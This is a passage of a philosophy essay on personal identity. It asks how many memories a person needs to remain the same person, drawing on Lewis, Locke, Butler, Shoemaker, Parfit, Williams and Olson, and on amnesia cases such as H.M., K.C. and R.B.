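Lewis treats a person as made up of person-stages. In *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) compares a person to a train, which is the longest set of coupled cars. Three cars from the middle are not a train, because they belong to a longer one. Similarly, the NYU handout *Lewis* (2001) explains that someone's Tuesday stages do not make up a person on their own. For Lewis, a person is the largest collection of stages in which every stage has the right psychological relation to all the others. The comparison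 is imperfect, because the first car is coupled to the last only through the cars between them, whereas Lewis requires each stage to be related directly to every other.

If stages up to 137 years apart are closely enough related, and stages further apart are not, each person in Methuselah's life lasts 137 years. One exists from birth to age 137, another from age 1 to 138, and so on until the last, which begins at 832. When Methuselah speaks at 500, every person who began between 363 and 500 is speaking. Lewis can still say that only one person is speaking, by counting persons who share a stage at that time as one. Uzquiano, in *Survival and Identity*, calls this counting by tensed identity.

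This theory also avoids the contradiction in Reid's story of the brave officer. One person includes Methuselah's stages at birth and at 100, and another includes his stages at 100 and at 200, but no person includes his stages at both birth and 200. Being stages of one person is not transitive, so Lewis doesn't have to assign those two stages to the same person, and each person is still identical only with itself.

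Noonan shows that the overlap doesn't just depend on the choice of 137 years, because it follows from two claims that Lewis's conclusion makes hard to avoid. The first is that for any two neighbouring years, some person is present in both. The second is that nobody is present in both the first year and the nine-hundredth. Suppose the person present in the first year ceases to exist at the end of year 400. Someone is present in both year 400 and year 401, and it can't be the same person. So two people were in Methuselah's place in year 400, thinking the same thoughts.

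Lewis agrees that identity cannot come in degrees. But the relation between a person's stages can, so he needs a cut-off for how strong it must be. Suppose, for illustration, that connectedness starts at 1 and falls evenly to zero over 137 years. After t years it is 1 − t/137, so if the cut-off is c, each person lasts 137 × (1 − c) years.

| Smallest share of connections allowed | How long each person lasts |
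|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.7 years |
| 0.5 | 68.5 years |
| 0.1 | 123.3 years |
| 0.005 (five in a thousand) | 136.3 years |

If Ruth's connections faded at the same rate, a cut-off of 0.9 would mean that no one person included her at both sixteen and thirty. With a cut-off of 0.5, one person could include her at both those ages, but not at both eleven and eighty. With a cut-off of 0.005, one person could include her whole life, though her memories would be the same under all three cut-offs.

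So nobody could find the right cut-off by studying Methuselah's memory more closely. A defender of Lewis might choose one that fits ordinary speech, in which an eighty-year life belongs to one person. At this rate of fading, any cut-off up to about 0.41 would fit, including 0.005, so the defender could use ordinary speech to rule out higher cut-offs but not to choose among the rest.

On a chain theory, Methuselah is one person for all 969 years, whichever cut-off in the table is used. Under the same assumption, he loses only about one fifty-thousandth of his connections each day, so he meets every cut-off from one day to the next.

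Parfit defends this result. Lewis had called it an "extravagance" to say that creatures as short-lived as people become different people. Parfit replies that saying this usually means only that someone has changed, which is often true of ordinary people, because their psychological connections weaken over the years too. He thinks we are justified in saying that someone has ceased to exist only if there is a break in continuity, and Methuselah's slow forgetting never causes one.

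Parfit's reply is the more convincing account of Methuselah. It accepts that he changes completely, without treating his life as the lives of many overlapping people. But it works because Methuselah never loses much at once. If he woke one morning with only five of his thousand connections, whether he had survived would again depend on how many connections are enough.

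## Would a few of another person's memories make someone that person?

Suppose a surgeon copies Ruth's five memories into a woman who already has a life of her own. The woman now seems to remember quarrelling over the coat and falling from the jetty. Locke's chapter suggests that remembering one of Nestor's actions is enough to make a man Nestor, so five memories should be more than enough to make her Ruth, although Locke was uneasy about cases like this.

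### Locke's worry about transferred memories

In section 13 of his chapter, Locke asks whether one thinking substance, such as a soul, could pass its consciousness of past actions to another. He sees nothing to prevent it. He argues that a memory is only a present representation of a past action, and dreams show that people can represent things to themselves that never happened. One soul might therefore seem to remember doing "what it never did" but some other agent did. Locke trusts that God, being good, would not let such a "fatal error" bring reward or punishment on the wrong creature.

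Locke's own theory makes it hard to see what the error would be. If remembering a murder makes someone the murderer, a soul that receives the memory becomes part of the guilty person, and punishing that person is just. A few lines later, Locke says that two thinking substances could make one person if the same consciousness passed between them. A defender might reply that the error concerns only souls, since the receiving soul did nothing. But Locke holds that punishment is for persons, not substances, so God would have no injustice to prevent. The appeal to God makes better sense if Locke thought, at least here, that someone could remember committing a crime and still be innocent of it, in which case one memory is not enough to make someone the person who committed the crime.

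### Butler's objection

In 1736 the English clergyman Joseph Butler raised a more general objection in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed*. He thought it obvious that being aware of one's own identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". He compared this awareness with knowledge. Nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining, so knowing this cannot make it rain. Similarly, if Ruth can remember only what she herself did, her memory of the quarrel cannot be what makes her the person who quarrelled.

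*Personal identity and mental time travel* (Schechtman, 2024) explains why a memory theory of identity has to count only genuine memories. Otherwise, it would imply that someone who sincerely claims to remember leading the Norman army at the Battle of Hastings is William the Conqueror. But the obvious reason for calling her memory a delusion is that she is not William. The theory would then be circular, because it would use memory to determine her identity while relying on her identity to determine whether the memory is genuine.

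### Quasi-memory

The five memories in Ruth's case avoid this circle because "memory" has a weaker meaning there. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, worked that meaning out. Ordinarily, someone remembers an event only if she herself was aware of it when it happened. Shoemaker drops "she herself" and requires only that somebody was. He calls the result quasi-memory. In Parfit's version, a person has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if:

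1. she seems to remember having the experience,
2. someone did have it, and
3. her apparent memory depends causally, in the right kind of way, on that experience.

A historian who merely knows what William did doesn't have a quasi-memory of it, because he doesn't seem to remember it. The requirement that someone had the experience excludes pure invention, but not the woman who talks about Hastings, because William did lead the army. Only the causal condition excludes her, because his experience didn't cause her impression. Ordinary memories meet all three conditions, so they are quasi-memories of one's own past. None of the conditions specifies who had the original experience, so a theory can use quasi-memory to explain identity without assuming it.

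Shoemaker first describes quasi-memory without the causal condition to show how much depends on it. If a quasi-memory only had to match some past experience, a man could quasi-remember a stone rolling down a hill when no stone had rolled all the way down any hill. Each part of his impression might match a different person's sighting of a different stone on a different hill. He also could not say that a street he quasi-remembered was in New York, because it might be in an exact duplicate of the city. If the past experience must have caused the impression, someone could in principle trace the impression to one place, one time and one observer.

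Not every cause will do, as the case of Parfit's climber and the shout showed. Shoemaker does not define the right kind of cause in general, but he argues that people can recognise it without first deciding who anyone is. In his example, surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and the man who wakes up, "Brownson", seems to remember Brown's life. Since he has Brown's brain, it is reasonable to think that if Brown's life had gone differently, Brownson's apparent memories would have been different too. That establishes the causal link without settling whether Brownson is Brown. The stranger passes the same test, because if Ruth had fallen from a wall instead of a jetty, the surgeon would have copied a memory of that fall.

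Parfit considers another way to understand Butler, on which memory makes people directly aware of themselves as a single continuing subject. In reply, he imagines thinking "Snow is falling" just before a machine copies him. His replica wakes up on Mars, seems to remember having that thought, and then thinks, "So it must be cold." The replica would believe that he had both thoughts, but Parfit, who is still alive on Earth, had the first one. The replica's experience is just like that of someone who really had both, so the experience cannot reveal a continuing subject.

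According to Roache's *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, John McDowell, Quassim Cassam and David Wiggins object that the idea of quasi-memory depends on the idea of memory and so cannot replace it. Buford's *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) criticises McDowell's version of this objection. Morgan thinks nobody could have a memory-like relation to somebody else's past. McDowell, Cassam and Wiggins may be right about how people come to understand quasi-memory. But Butler's circle concerns what must be true for someone to have a quasi-memory, and they need not be the person who had the experience.

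The reply to Butler creates a problem for anyone who thinks that five memories are enough. Roache (2006) points out that from a quasi-memory of doing something, a person can infer only that somebody did it. Whether she did it herself depends on what else identity requires. A memory theorist who uses quasi-memory to avoid circularity therefore needs a further condition before concluding that the stranger is Ruth.

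### Jane's memories of Venice

Parfit imagines that neurosurgeons can copy memory traces, the brain changes that preserve memories. Jane agrees to receive some of Paul's. When she wakes, she seems to remember walking across a marble square and looking over the water at a white church. She recognises the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice. She has never been to Italy, but Paul often goes there. She also seems to remember lightning that forked and struck both the bell tower and the red funnel of a tugboat. Paul remembers it too, and has kept the newspaper that reported it.

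Parfit concludes that Jane should not dismiss this as a delusion. She knows, from the inside, part of what that day was like for Paul. Some memories will obviously be his, as when she seems to remember shaving and seeing Paul's face in the mirror. But she might also vividly remember hearing a tune and have no idea which of them heard it.

Jane has some of Paul's memories, but not his other memories, character, body or brain. On the simple memory theory, she and Paul are both the person who saw the lightning. On bodily and brain theories, she is still Jane, and Parfit agrees. He says that "a few" such connections don't count under his criterion, which requires overlapping chains of many. He doesn't say how many are a few, but this case doesn't require a precise answer, because Jane has kept all of her own mental life and Paul is still alive to compare memories with her.

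### Many memories and little else

Other cases involve many more memories. In an essay from the 1950s, Bernard Williams imagined a man called Charles who wakes up claiming to remember doing things he never did. His claims all fit the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Those that historians can check are correct, and the rest plausibly fill gaps in the historical record. Charles has also forgotten things he used to remember about his own life.

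Charles seems to remember Fawkes's life, but he has neither Fawkes's body nor any known link with him. On the simple memory theory he is Fawkes, provided these are memories. On a theory that uses quasi-memory, they count only if they derive from what Fawkes experienced. Their perfect fit with Fawkes's life is good evidence of some connection, but if it were a coincidence, Charles would have no quasi-memories of that life. Even a real connection would supply only memories, while Parfit also counts lasting beliefs, desires and intentions. Williams thought that Charles was not Fawkes and that identity requires the same body. He argued that the same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert. They could not both be Fawkes, and neither would have a better claim.

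In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3*, Max More imagines a timid man who remembers being Churchill but lacks Churchill's character. More says that this man would not be Churchill even if he had lost all his own memories, so long as enough of the man's other characteristics remained. Knowing how to plan a battle or a national budget would not change this. Some part of Churchill might have survived, but too little to comfort Churchill's friends and family. More allows that the man would have more of Churchill in him if the memories made him start acting like Churchill.

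Whether Parfit agrees depends on how he weights the connections. Suppose Churchill had 1,000 psychological features and 700 of them were memories. If they all count equally, the timid man has 70 per cent of them, which is above Parfit's threshold of half. With the invented weights used earlier, memories get 700 points out of 3,000, so he has only 23 per cent. He is Churchill under either weighting according to the simple memory theory, and he is still the man he always was according to a bodily theory.

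In judging whether someone had a past life, Parfit considers what carried the memories rather than how many there are. He imagines a Japanese woman who claims to remember being a Celtic hunter and warrior in the Bronze Age. She says that she buried a bracelet shaped like two fighting dragons beside a particular megalith, just before the battle in which she was killed. Archaeologists find the bracelet there, in ground undisturbed for at least 2,000 years. If most people made claims like this, and the claims kept proving correct, Parfit thinks we might have to accept that they had quasi-memories of earlier lives. Since the woman does not have the warrior's brain, we might also have to accept that something purely mental had carried the memories, and that this thing was what each person really is.

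The woman has detailed memories of the warrior's life, but she has a different body and a continuous Japanese life of her own. By Parfit's psychological criterion, adding a few of the warrior's memories to that life could not make her the warrior; it would take far more. If she were the warrior because they had the same soul, her memories would only be evidence of this. Even a thousand memories would not prove it, since souls could pass memories to one another. Psychologists have studied experimentally what people are inclined to say about rebirth, but whatever people say, Parfit thinks that the evidence he describes does not exist.

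Locke once met a man who believed he had the soul of Socrates. Locke was willing to suppose that the man was right, but denied that he could be the same person as Socrates, because he was not conscious of anything Socrates had done or thought.

### Ten strangers with the same five memories

Williams's argument about Charles and Robert works just as well with five memories. Suppose the surgeon copies Ruth's five memories into ten women. If five are enough, each woman is Ruth, and by transitivity each is the same person as all the others. The theory then wrongly implies that 45 pairs of different women are each a single person. If one woman instead receives five memories from each of ten donors, she is all ten of them, so they must have been one person all along, even if they were alive at the same time and never met.

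Butler accused some of Locke's followers of asserting that "any number of Persons whatever may be the same Person", and thought that stating this was enough to refute it. Locke himself went some way towards the claim. He said that if the same consciousness acted in two bodies at different times, or "by intervals", there would be one person in both, just as there is one man in two suits of clothes. But treating ten women who are awake at the same time in different houses as one person would break the rule that opens his chapter, that one thing cannot be in two places at once.

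The argument would still hold if the requirement rose from five memories to 500 or 1,000. Copying a memory leaves the original where it was, so a surgeon could give all ten women every memory that Ruth has. In a passage that Shoemaker quotes, Williams says that identity is "a one-one relation", while any number of people could make sincere memory claims that fit one life. A memory theory therefore needs some further condition, however many memories it requires.

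### How far does a ban on branching help?

Shoemaker adds that the causal chain must not branch. It can branch by dividing, so that two people who exist at the same time quasi-remember the same life, or by merging, so that one person quasi-remembers the lives of two people who existed at the same time. He holds that if neither happens, anyone who quasi-remembers an action from the inside is the person who did it.

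The ban stops all ten women from being Ruth. Taken literally, though, it also gives the strongest case that five memories could be enough. Suppose that after Ruth's death a child is born with her five memories and no other past, and no one else is a candidate for being Ruth. Nothing has branched, so under Shoemaker's rule the child is Ruth, and even one memory would have been enough. Few people would accept this about a child who has none of Ruth's character, attachments or plans. Shoemaker was thinking mainly of people who remember their lives in the ordinary way, and his rule sets no minimum because such people would easily meet one.

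If a few memories are enough to make a chain branch, the ban on branching may also rule out the survival of people who obviously survive. The chain that starts with Paul seeing the lightning now leads to both Jane and Paul. If that counts as branching, Paul no longer meets the condition for being the man who saw it, just because Jane has a copy of his memory. Jane's claim to her own childhood is also in doubt, because her chain now merges with Paul's.

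Shoemaker discusses the same difficulty with an imaginary case in which blood stores memories and a transfusion sometimes gives the patient a few of the donor's. Nobody would deny that the donor did the things he remembers, or that the patient is the same person as before. Shoemaker compares the patient's memories to a river with small tributaries. The patient's own memories should outnumber those from any one donor, because otherwise that donor's memories would be the main stream.

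Under this rule, the effect of the five memories depends on what else the recipient remembers. A woman with a thousand memories of her own remains herself when she receives Ruth's five. A woman with severe amnesia, who has only three of her own, now has more memories from Ruth's life than from hers, so Ruth's life is the main stream. The comparison also depends on how we count memories. If each of the amnesiac's three memories covered a whole summer and we counted each day separately, her own would outnumber Ruth's.

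Shoemaker uses the rule only to show that someone who quasi-remembers an action may think she is more likely to have done it than any other particular person. This doesn't mean that she probably did it. Suppose a woman has 400 memories of her own, 350 of Ruth's and 250 of Ruth's sister's. More of the memories are hers than either of the others', but a memory picked at random has a 60 per cent chance of being someone else's.

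The rule also does not replace the ban on division. The surgeon could give Ruth's five memories to ten women who each have three of their own, and Ruth would be the main stream in all of them. If the two rules are combined, five memories are enough only for someone who has fewer than five from any other source and has no rival. Whether one of the women is Ruth then depends on what happens to the others. She is Ruth if the other nine operations fail but not if any of them succeeds, even though her brain and memories are the same either way.

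Bodily theorists sometimes treat the multiplication argument as a reason to prefer their view, but they may need a similar rule, since Shoemaker also imagines a man's body splitting like an amoeba into two physiologically identical bodies. Neither bodies nor memories multiply like this in real life. The argument shows that no number of memories is sufficient by itself, but not that the missing condition must be bodily.

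### Can a memory move on its own?

All these cases assume that a surgeon can move a memory from one mind to another without changing what it is a memory of. Schechtman challenged this assumption in 1990. According to Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, she argued that any supposed quasi-memory will either be a delusion or presuppose that the person who has it is the person who had the experience.

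Ruth remembers shouting at her sister in the house where they both grew up, and she remembers her sister's remark about the coat as one more insult in a long series. If a stranger with no sister received the whole memory, she would seem to remember a sister and a childhood she never had, which looks like a delusion. The memory would be accurate if the sister and the childhood were hers, but calling them hers assumes she is Ruth. A surgeon could instead remove everything that refers to Ruth's life and leave only a coat, a hallway and a woman's raised voice. Schechtman replies that this no longer preserves what makes memory important to identity.

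Parfit can answer the charge of delusion. He says ordinary memories come with the belief that they are of one's own experiences, but that this belief can be separated from them. Jane knows about the operation, so she can seem to remember the lightning without believing that she saw it. Similarly, someone who knows a stick in water is straight is not deluded just because it looks bent to her.

The charge that a transferred memory loses content is harder to answer. In a later version of her objection, Schechtman argues that the content of a memory depends partly on the rest of the person's psychology. The philosopher Sven Bernecker replies in *Further thoughts on memory* that content depends on a person's relations with her physical and social surroundings. On his view, the stranger's memory could still be about Ruth's sister. Even so, the remark about the coat would mean much less to the stranger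 than it did to Ruth.

Bernecker also argues that cases of amnesia count against Schechtman. If an old woman in Ruth's own body lost everything except the five memories, she would also lose most of their context. If the stranger's memory of the quarrel is too isolated to count, hers may be too. Yet most people would find it odd to deny that she remembers the quarrel. It is more plausible that both women remember it but have lost some of what it meant. If so, Schechtman's objection doesn't show that memories can't be transferred, but it does show that five isolated memories preserve less of Ruth than the same five did when she had a thousand others.

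Schechtman's 2024 paper notes that theories of quasi-memory rely on a 1960s picture in which an experience leaves a physical trace that later produces the memory. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian now argues that a genuine memory needs no causal connection with the event, only a properly working mental system that aims to represent an event from one's personal past. If he is right, there may sometimes be no trace of the fall from the jetty for the surgeon to copy. But a memory theorist could not use Michaelian's account to define identity without returning to Butler's circle, because we must already know whose past it is to call it "one's personal past".

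### A man whose memories did not feel like his own

A real case may illustrate Parfit's claim that a person can have a memory without believing it is their own. A car hit R.B., a 43-year-old engineer, while he was cycling. Klein and Nichols report that afterwards he could recall scenes from his earlier life at will and knew when and where they had happened, but they did not seem to be his. He could picture himself as a child on a beach in New London with his family, but said it was "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". His memories of events after the accident did feel like his own, and he never doubted intellectually that the earlier life was his.

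Klein and Nichols argue that R.B. escapes Schechtman's dilemma. His memories were not delusions, since other people confirmed them and he did not doubt what they showed. They did not presuppose identity either, because he thought of the boy on the beach much as he thought of his mother on the beach. Klein and Nichols conclude that the feeling that a memory is one's own is separate from the memory's content.

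Roache doubts that R.B.'s memories were normal in every other way. R.B. said that recalling his student days had "the feeling of imagining", which suggests that they did not feel like memories. His remark that the beach scene "was not my memory" is also ambiguous, because he might have stressed either "my" or "memory". Roache adds that a theory of identity based on memory is compatible with an occasional abnormal memory if many others are intact.

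In *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, Klein (2016) answers by quoting R.B. further. R.B. said that he watched the scenes as if they were a movie about himself that he had not made, and that he did not feel he had been there. Klein also points out that the feeling of ownership came back, so if the scenes had been imaginings, an unprecedented number of them would have had to turn into memories within months.

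Klein has the stronger argument, although the evidence comes from one man's descriptions of an experience that is hard to put into words. *The experience of ownership in memory* (2019), which also defends the feeling of ownership as real, describes R.B. as the one relatively clear case of disowned memory. His case supports Parfit's claim that a memory can be separated from the belief that the remembered experience was one's own. But R.B. was recalling his own past with his own brain, so his case doesn't show that a memory would survive being moved to someone else's brain.

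R.B.'s recovery is also evidence against the idea that feeling a memory is one's own makes someone the person who had the experience. The feeling returned to one memory at a time, at random, and he might feel that one memory was his but not another connected with it. After about eight months, he said, it was "as if once enough individual memories were owned, it was all owned". If the feeling made him the person in the memory, he would have become the boy on the beach on one day and the student at MIT on another. It is much more likely that he had been both of them throughout. Similarly, if the stranger woke up feeling certain that all five of Ruth's memories were her own, that feeling would not make her Ruth.

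## Can someone remain the same person with few memories or none?

R.B. kept his memories and lost only the feeling that they were his. Other patients have lost the memories themselves, and at least one had fewer left than the five in Ruth's case. If identity requires a minimum number of memories of experiences, these patients may no longer be the same people they were before they fell ill. But if they clearly are the same people, the minimum must be very low or zero.

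### What amnesia takes and what it leaves

Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new memories after brain damage, and retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before the damage. Many patients have both. According to *Mild Traumatic Brain Injury and Functional Amnesia*, people rarely forget facts such as their own names when physical damage causes retrograde amnesia, though they often do in dissociative amnesia, which has psychological causes.

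The most famous patient is Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from both of his temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures eased, but *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that he could afterwards hold new information for only about 30 seconds. His intelligence survived, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at 44 and 112 in his early seventies.

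He also knew many facts about his early life. In GBH's *The patient who let us peek inside a brain in present tense* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin recalls that he could name his schools, some classmates and particular neighbours, and knew that his mother came from Ireland. But when he told stories about his youth, he gave only the gist, without a specific time or place. Over decades of testing, Corkin found only two exceptions, which she described to the Taipei Times in 2013. One was a plane ride he took as a teenager, a present for graduating from junior high school. The other was the time he stole a cigarette from his father, smoked it, was sick and got into trouble. He described both in great emotional detail.

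Researchers disagree about whether the brain regions that H.M. lost are needed for old memories or only for recent ones. Steinvorth, Levine and Corkin (2005) tested him and another patient, W.R., and concluded in *Medial temporal lobe structures are needed to re-experience remote autobiographical memories* that people need these regions to relive even the distant past.

K.C., a Canadian, injured his head in a motorcycle accident in 1981. *Memory as Social Glue* describes damage across much of his brain, including the loss of nearly all of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. He could not relive any event from his life or imagine one in his future. He still knew most of the facts he had learned about himself and the world before the accident, and his language and reasoning were intact.

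The English musician Clive Wearing lost even more after a brain infection. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes his case as one of the most severe ever reported. He wrote in his diary, minute by minute, that he was now awake, and one entry reads "this illness has been like death till now". Yet he could still play the piano, and he recognised his wife with delight each time she came into the room.

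Some people have never had more than a few experience memories. *Fragments of Self* (Salim, Dickson and Collings, 2026) describes a 60-year-old military veteran who had always had difficulty recalling events from his own life. He knew about his past mainly from family and friends. He went to a memory clinic because some recent quarrels had made him worry about dementia. A scan showed what was probably an air-gun pellet lodged beneath his right eye socket, but he did not remember how it got there. He scored 95 out of 100 on a cognitive test and managed everyday life normally.

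H.M. is a difficult case for any theory that counts only experience memories, even one that uses a chain. While he was awake, his 30-second memories overlapped and could link each moment to the next. Sleep broke this chain, because in the morning he remembered nothing of the day before. His memories of the cigarette and the plane ride connected every later day to his youth, but did not connect those days to one another. Grice's general, who remembers only his childhood, is in the same position. If two memories are too few for a link, and the chain must run forwards from each day to the next, then a different person woke up each morning for 55 years, or about 20,000 people in total.

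Locke might have accepted something like this, since he said that a man who irretrievably loses part of his past is no longer the same person who lived it. But it is very hard to believe this about H.M., whom Corkin met in 1962 and knew until he died. She told MIT News that he "had a sense of self, he had values", and a wonderful sense of humour. A memory-only theorist has to deny that he was the same man throughout. Still, his case doesn't prove that no memories are needed, because someone has to judge that he was the same man.

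It also leaves Ruth's case open. The later subject has only the five memories, while H.M. had three fewer but had much else from his earlier life.

### Patients who know what they are like

The American psychologist Stanley Klein, who also studied R.B., found that people can know their own character traits without recalling any experiences that show them. Someone who thinks of herself as stubborn can usually remember times when she would not give way, but she could know she is stubborn without remembering any of them.

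Klein (2012), in *The sense of diachronic personal identity*, describes D.B., a 79-year-old man whose brain had been short of oxygen during a cardiac arrest. He could not recall anything he had ever done or experienced. His knowledge of facts also had gaps. He knew where he was born but not in what year, and he said that the British had discovered America in 1812. Klein and his colleagues twice asked him to judge how well a list of personality traits described him. His two sets of answers were consistent with each other and agreed with those of his daughter, with whom he lived. According to Klein's later paper *Sameness and the self*, his knowledge of his own traits was indistinguishable from that of healthy people his age.

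Klein thinks that the brain stores summaries of a person's traits separately from memories of events and from other facts about her. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* proposes instead that patients judge their traits by introspection when asked. A comparison of two patients favours Klein. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who could no longer learn new facts, did not update her opinion of herself as the disease changed her personality. K.C., whose memory for facts was largely intact, was mostly able to do so. If introspection were enough, K.R. should have noticed how she had changed. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* reports both cases but notes that they don't rule out every rival explanation.

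K.C.'s case also shows that a person can know his traits without having kept them. Before the accident he was extroverted and sought out thrills, and afterwards he was quiet and reserved. His opinion of himself could be accurate because he knew his new personality, but that knowledge did not connect him with the old one. In a psychological theory, identity depends on whether the traits themselves last. D.B.'s results are relevant mainly because they suggest that he still had a definite character, which his daughter recognised.

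Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, distinguishes the evidence people have for being the same from their feeling of being the same, and sets aside the question of who is numerically the same person as whom. Davis, Tippett and Addis (2026), in *Towards a comprehensive understanding of the processes underlying phenomenological continuity*, reviewed 153 publications on the feeling of being the same. They report that people who have lost much of their memory for experiences, through Alzheimer's disease or damage to the hippocampus, are as likely as healthy people to say that they are fundamentally the same person as before. Older adults have a stronger sense of continuity than younger ones, although they remember events less well.

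Davis and her colleagues suggest that some patients may rely on a few surviving "islands" of memory, as H.M. may have relied on his memories of the cigarette and the plane ride. Others may rely on their habits, on living in the same body, or on a stable course of life. Much of this is still theory. The review found no study that directly tested whether people who cannot properly sense their internal bodily states also lose the feeling of continuity.

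The evidence is mixed. The same review describes H.M. as having a profound sense of being stuck in the present. People normally remember new material better if they relate it to themselves, but *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* reports that this advantage disappears in people who have lost their memories of the past. So losing those memories seems to change how people think about themselves, even when they still feel they are the same.

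### Craver on amnesic selves

The philosopher Carl Craver, who worked with K.C., argues that people with episodic amnesia remain selves. He thinks that many claims about what they lack come from imagining their condition instead of testing it. In *Those with episodic amnesia are not 'stuck in time'*, published by Washington University in St. Louis, he points out that nobody had checked what they know about time. When researchers did check, the results supported him. Servais and colleagues cite a finding that K.C. could reason about the long-term consequences of his decisions, although he could not picture his own future. Craver's publication list at the university includes a study that found no sign of impulsive or risky behaviour in one person with episodic amnesia, and another that found that people with the condition can still construct a story.

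This is a strong case against the view that amnesia leaves a body with no self in it. But Craver's conclusion is about what kind of being the patient is now, and a Lockean could accept it. K.C. after 1981 might have been a self with plans, values and a sense of time, but not the same self who got on the motorcycle. This reply has some force because his personality changed, so his old character cannot be what connects the two. They are still connected by a large stock of knowledge and by his language, intellect and brain. Whether that is enough depends on a theory of identity, which the experiments were not designed to test.

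### Parfit's concession

Parfit notes that most amnesiacs lose only their experience memories and some facts about their own lives. They still know other facts and how to speak or swim. He says people may reasonably think the remaining kinds of continuity are important enough to provide personal identity "in the absence of memory". People who think this will hold, against Locke, that a person can survive complete amnesia.

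On this version of Parfit's theory, survival requires no memories, though it may require other features. In the earlier example, Ruth lost every memory. She kept 30 per cent of her features if they all counted equally, but about 77 per cent if memories had the lowest weight. Parfit's rule guarantees that she survives in the second case but leaves the first unsettled.

Parfit's concession doesn't help the woman who has five of Ruth's memories and nothing else from Ruth's life, because she lacks the other connections that preserve an amnesiac's identity. By his theory, someone with none of Ruth's memories but all of her character, opinions and plans has a much better claim to be Ruth than this woman does.

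### Connections that millions of people share

Some of the mental states that survive amnesia, such as speaking English or believing that the world is round, are shared by many people. Hershenov objected to letting such states continue the psychological chain for this reason. Suppose an illness leaves Ruth with only these states. If they are enough for the woman who wakes up to be Ruth, it is hard to see why every English-speaking adult isn't Ruth too.

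The usual answer is that a connection needs a cause as well as a resemblance. The woman who wakes believes the world is round because Ruth believed it yesterday, while her neighbour learned it at a different school. Philosophers sometimes put this in terms of types and tokens. The two women have the same type of belief but separate tokens of it, like two copies of a newspaper that print the same story.

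This answer deals with the neighbour, and it shows that the objection confuses how we tell Ruth apart from other people with what she needs to survive. She could survive without any distinguishing features, just as one of two white billiard balls lasts through the night as well as a ball of a unique colour does. Her beliefs are still her own when other people share them.

But a theorist who relies on tokens has to say what makes a belief the same token from one day to the next. If the explanation is that the belief stays in the same brain, Gustafsson can repeat his objection that the theory is no longer purely psychological.

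Parfit may not even have been able to give this answer. The widest version of his criterion allows any cause, and it is unclear whether a connection needs a cause at all. Gustafsson reports that when the philosopher Jeff McMahan asked Parfit about this, Parfit preferred the view that no causal dependence is needed. On that view, Ruth's neighbour really is connected to her by every belief they happen to share. Suppose that all adults in Ruth's town share 500 of her 1,000 features. If features count equally, each of them is strongly connected to Ruth as she was yesterday. Since Parfit also rules out branching, none of them would be Ruth, not even the woman in Ruth's bed. Parfit could avoid this by giving distinctive features more weight, as he suggests elsewhere, but then the common features would do little to make Ruth the same person after the illness.

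The objection therefore succeeds against a theory that counts mere resemblances, but not against one that requires each feature to persist in the normal way, which usually means in the same brain.

### Can the effects of a forgotten day connect people to it?

The philosopher Andrew Brennan argued in *Amnesia and Psychological Continuity* (1985) that amnesia is "perfectly compatible with psychological continuity". He starts from David Wiggins's restatement of Locke, which requires the later person to have "sufficient real or apparent recollection" of enough of what the earlier person did. Wiggins, like Parfit, does not specify a number of memories.

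Gustafsson describes an example of Brennan's in which an infection inside Pamela's skull stops her from forming memories for a time. When she wakes later, she remembers nothing of that episode. Brennan argues that she is still psychologically connected to it, because her state of mind on waking depends causally on her state of mind during it. If he is right, Parfit was wrong to say that the man who has taken the sleeping pill is on a branch line that ends when he falls asleep.

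Gustafsson has several doubts about Brennan's view. He thinks the infection causes the gap in Pamela's memory, not anything she thought or felt. To make her later state depend on her earlier one, Brennan would have to count the general working of her brain as part of her psychology, which would make his view hard to distinguish from a brain theory. Trivial effects might also count as connections, a risk Brennan himself recognised.

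Gustafsson's first doubt applies to the gap in Pamela's memory but not to everything else about her when she wakes. Suppose she was frightened during the episode and wakes up tense because of it. Then her fear, and not just the infection, explains how she feels. Something similar happens in real amnesia. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède reported shaking an amnesic patient's hand with a pin hidden in his palm. Later she would not take his hand, although she had no experience memory of the pin.

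Brennan is right that a forgotten experience can have psychological effects, but it is more doubtful that these effects are enough to preserve identity. A reluctance to shake hands is one connection, and Parfit thinks one is too few. Brennan's argument works best when a patient also keeps her beliefs and character, but then Parfit's own theory already connects her to the forgotten day.

### One living animal

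Other philosophers think the number is zero because no psychological connection is needed. In *The Human Animal* (1997), the philosopher Eric Olson argues that each of us is a human organism. An organism lasts as long as it stays alive, through breathing, circulation and other processes. A cat doesn't need to remember being a kitten to be the same animal, and Olson thinks people don't need such memories either. On his view, each of us was once an embryo that could not think, and might one day lie in a coma with no mental life.

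His main argument starts from the agreed point that when Ruth sits in a chair, a human animal with a working brain sits there too. It is hard to deny that this animal thinks. If Ruth is something other than the animal, two beings are thinking each of her thoughts, and she cannot tell which of them she is. It is much simpler to say that she is the animal. Psychological theorists reply that this sharing of thoughts is harmless, because the person and the animal are made of the same matter at the time, and that "I" refers to the person.

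On Olson's view, the old woman in Ruth's own body is Ruth whether she has 1,000 memories, five or none. The stranger and the child born after Ruth's death are not Ruth, however many of her memories they receive.

The main objection to Olson's view concerns transplants. Suppose a surgeon moves Ruth's cerebrum, the part of the brain responsible for thought and memory, into another body. The woman who wakes up there has all of Ruth's memories and character, while Ruth's own body stays behind, still breathing. Most people judge that Ruth has gone with her cerebrum. Olson's view implies that she is the body left behind, and he accepts this. He thinks people favor the other answer because they care about the woman with Ruth's mind, and that they could care about her in this way even if she were not Ruth.

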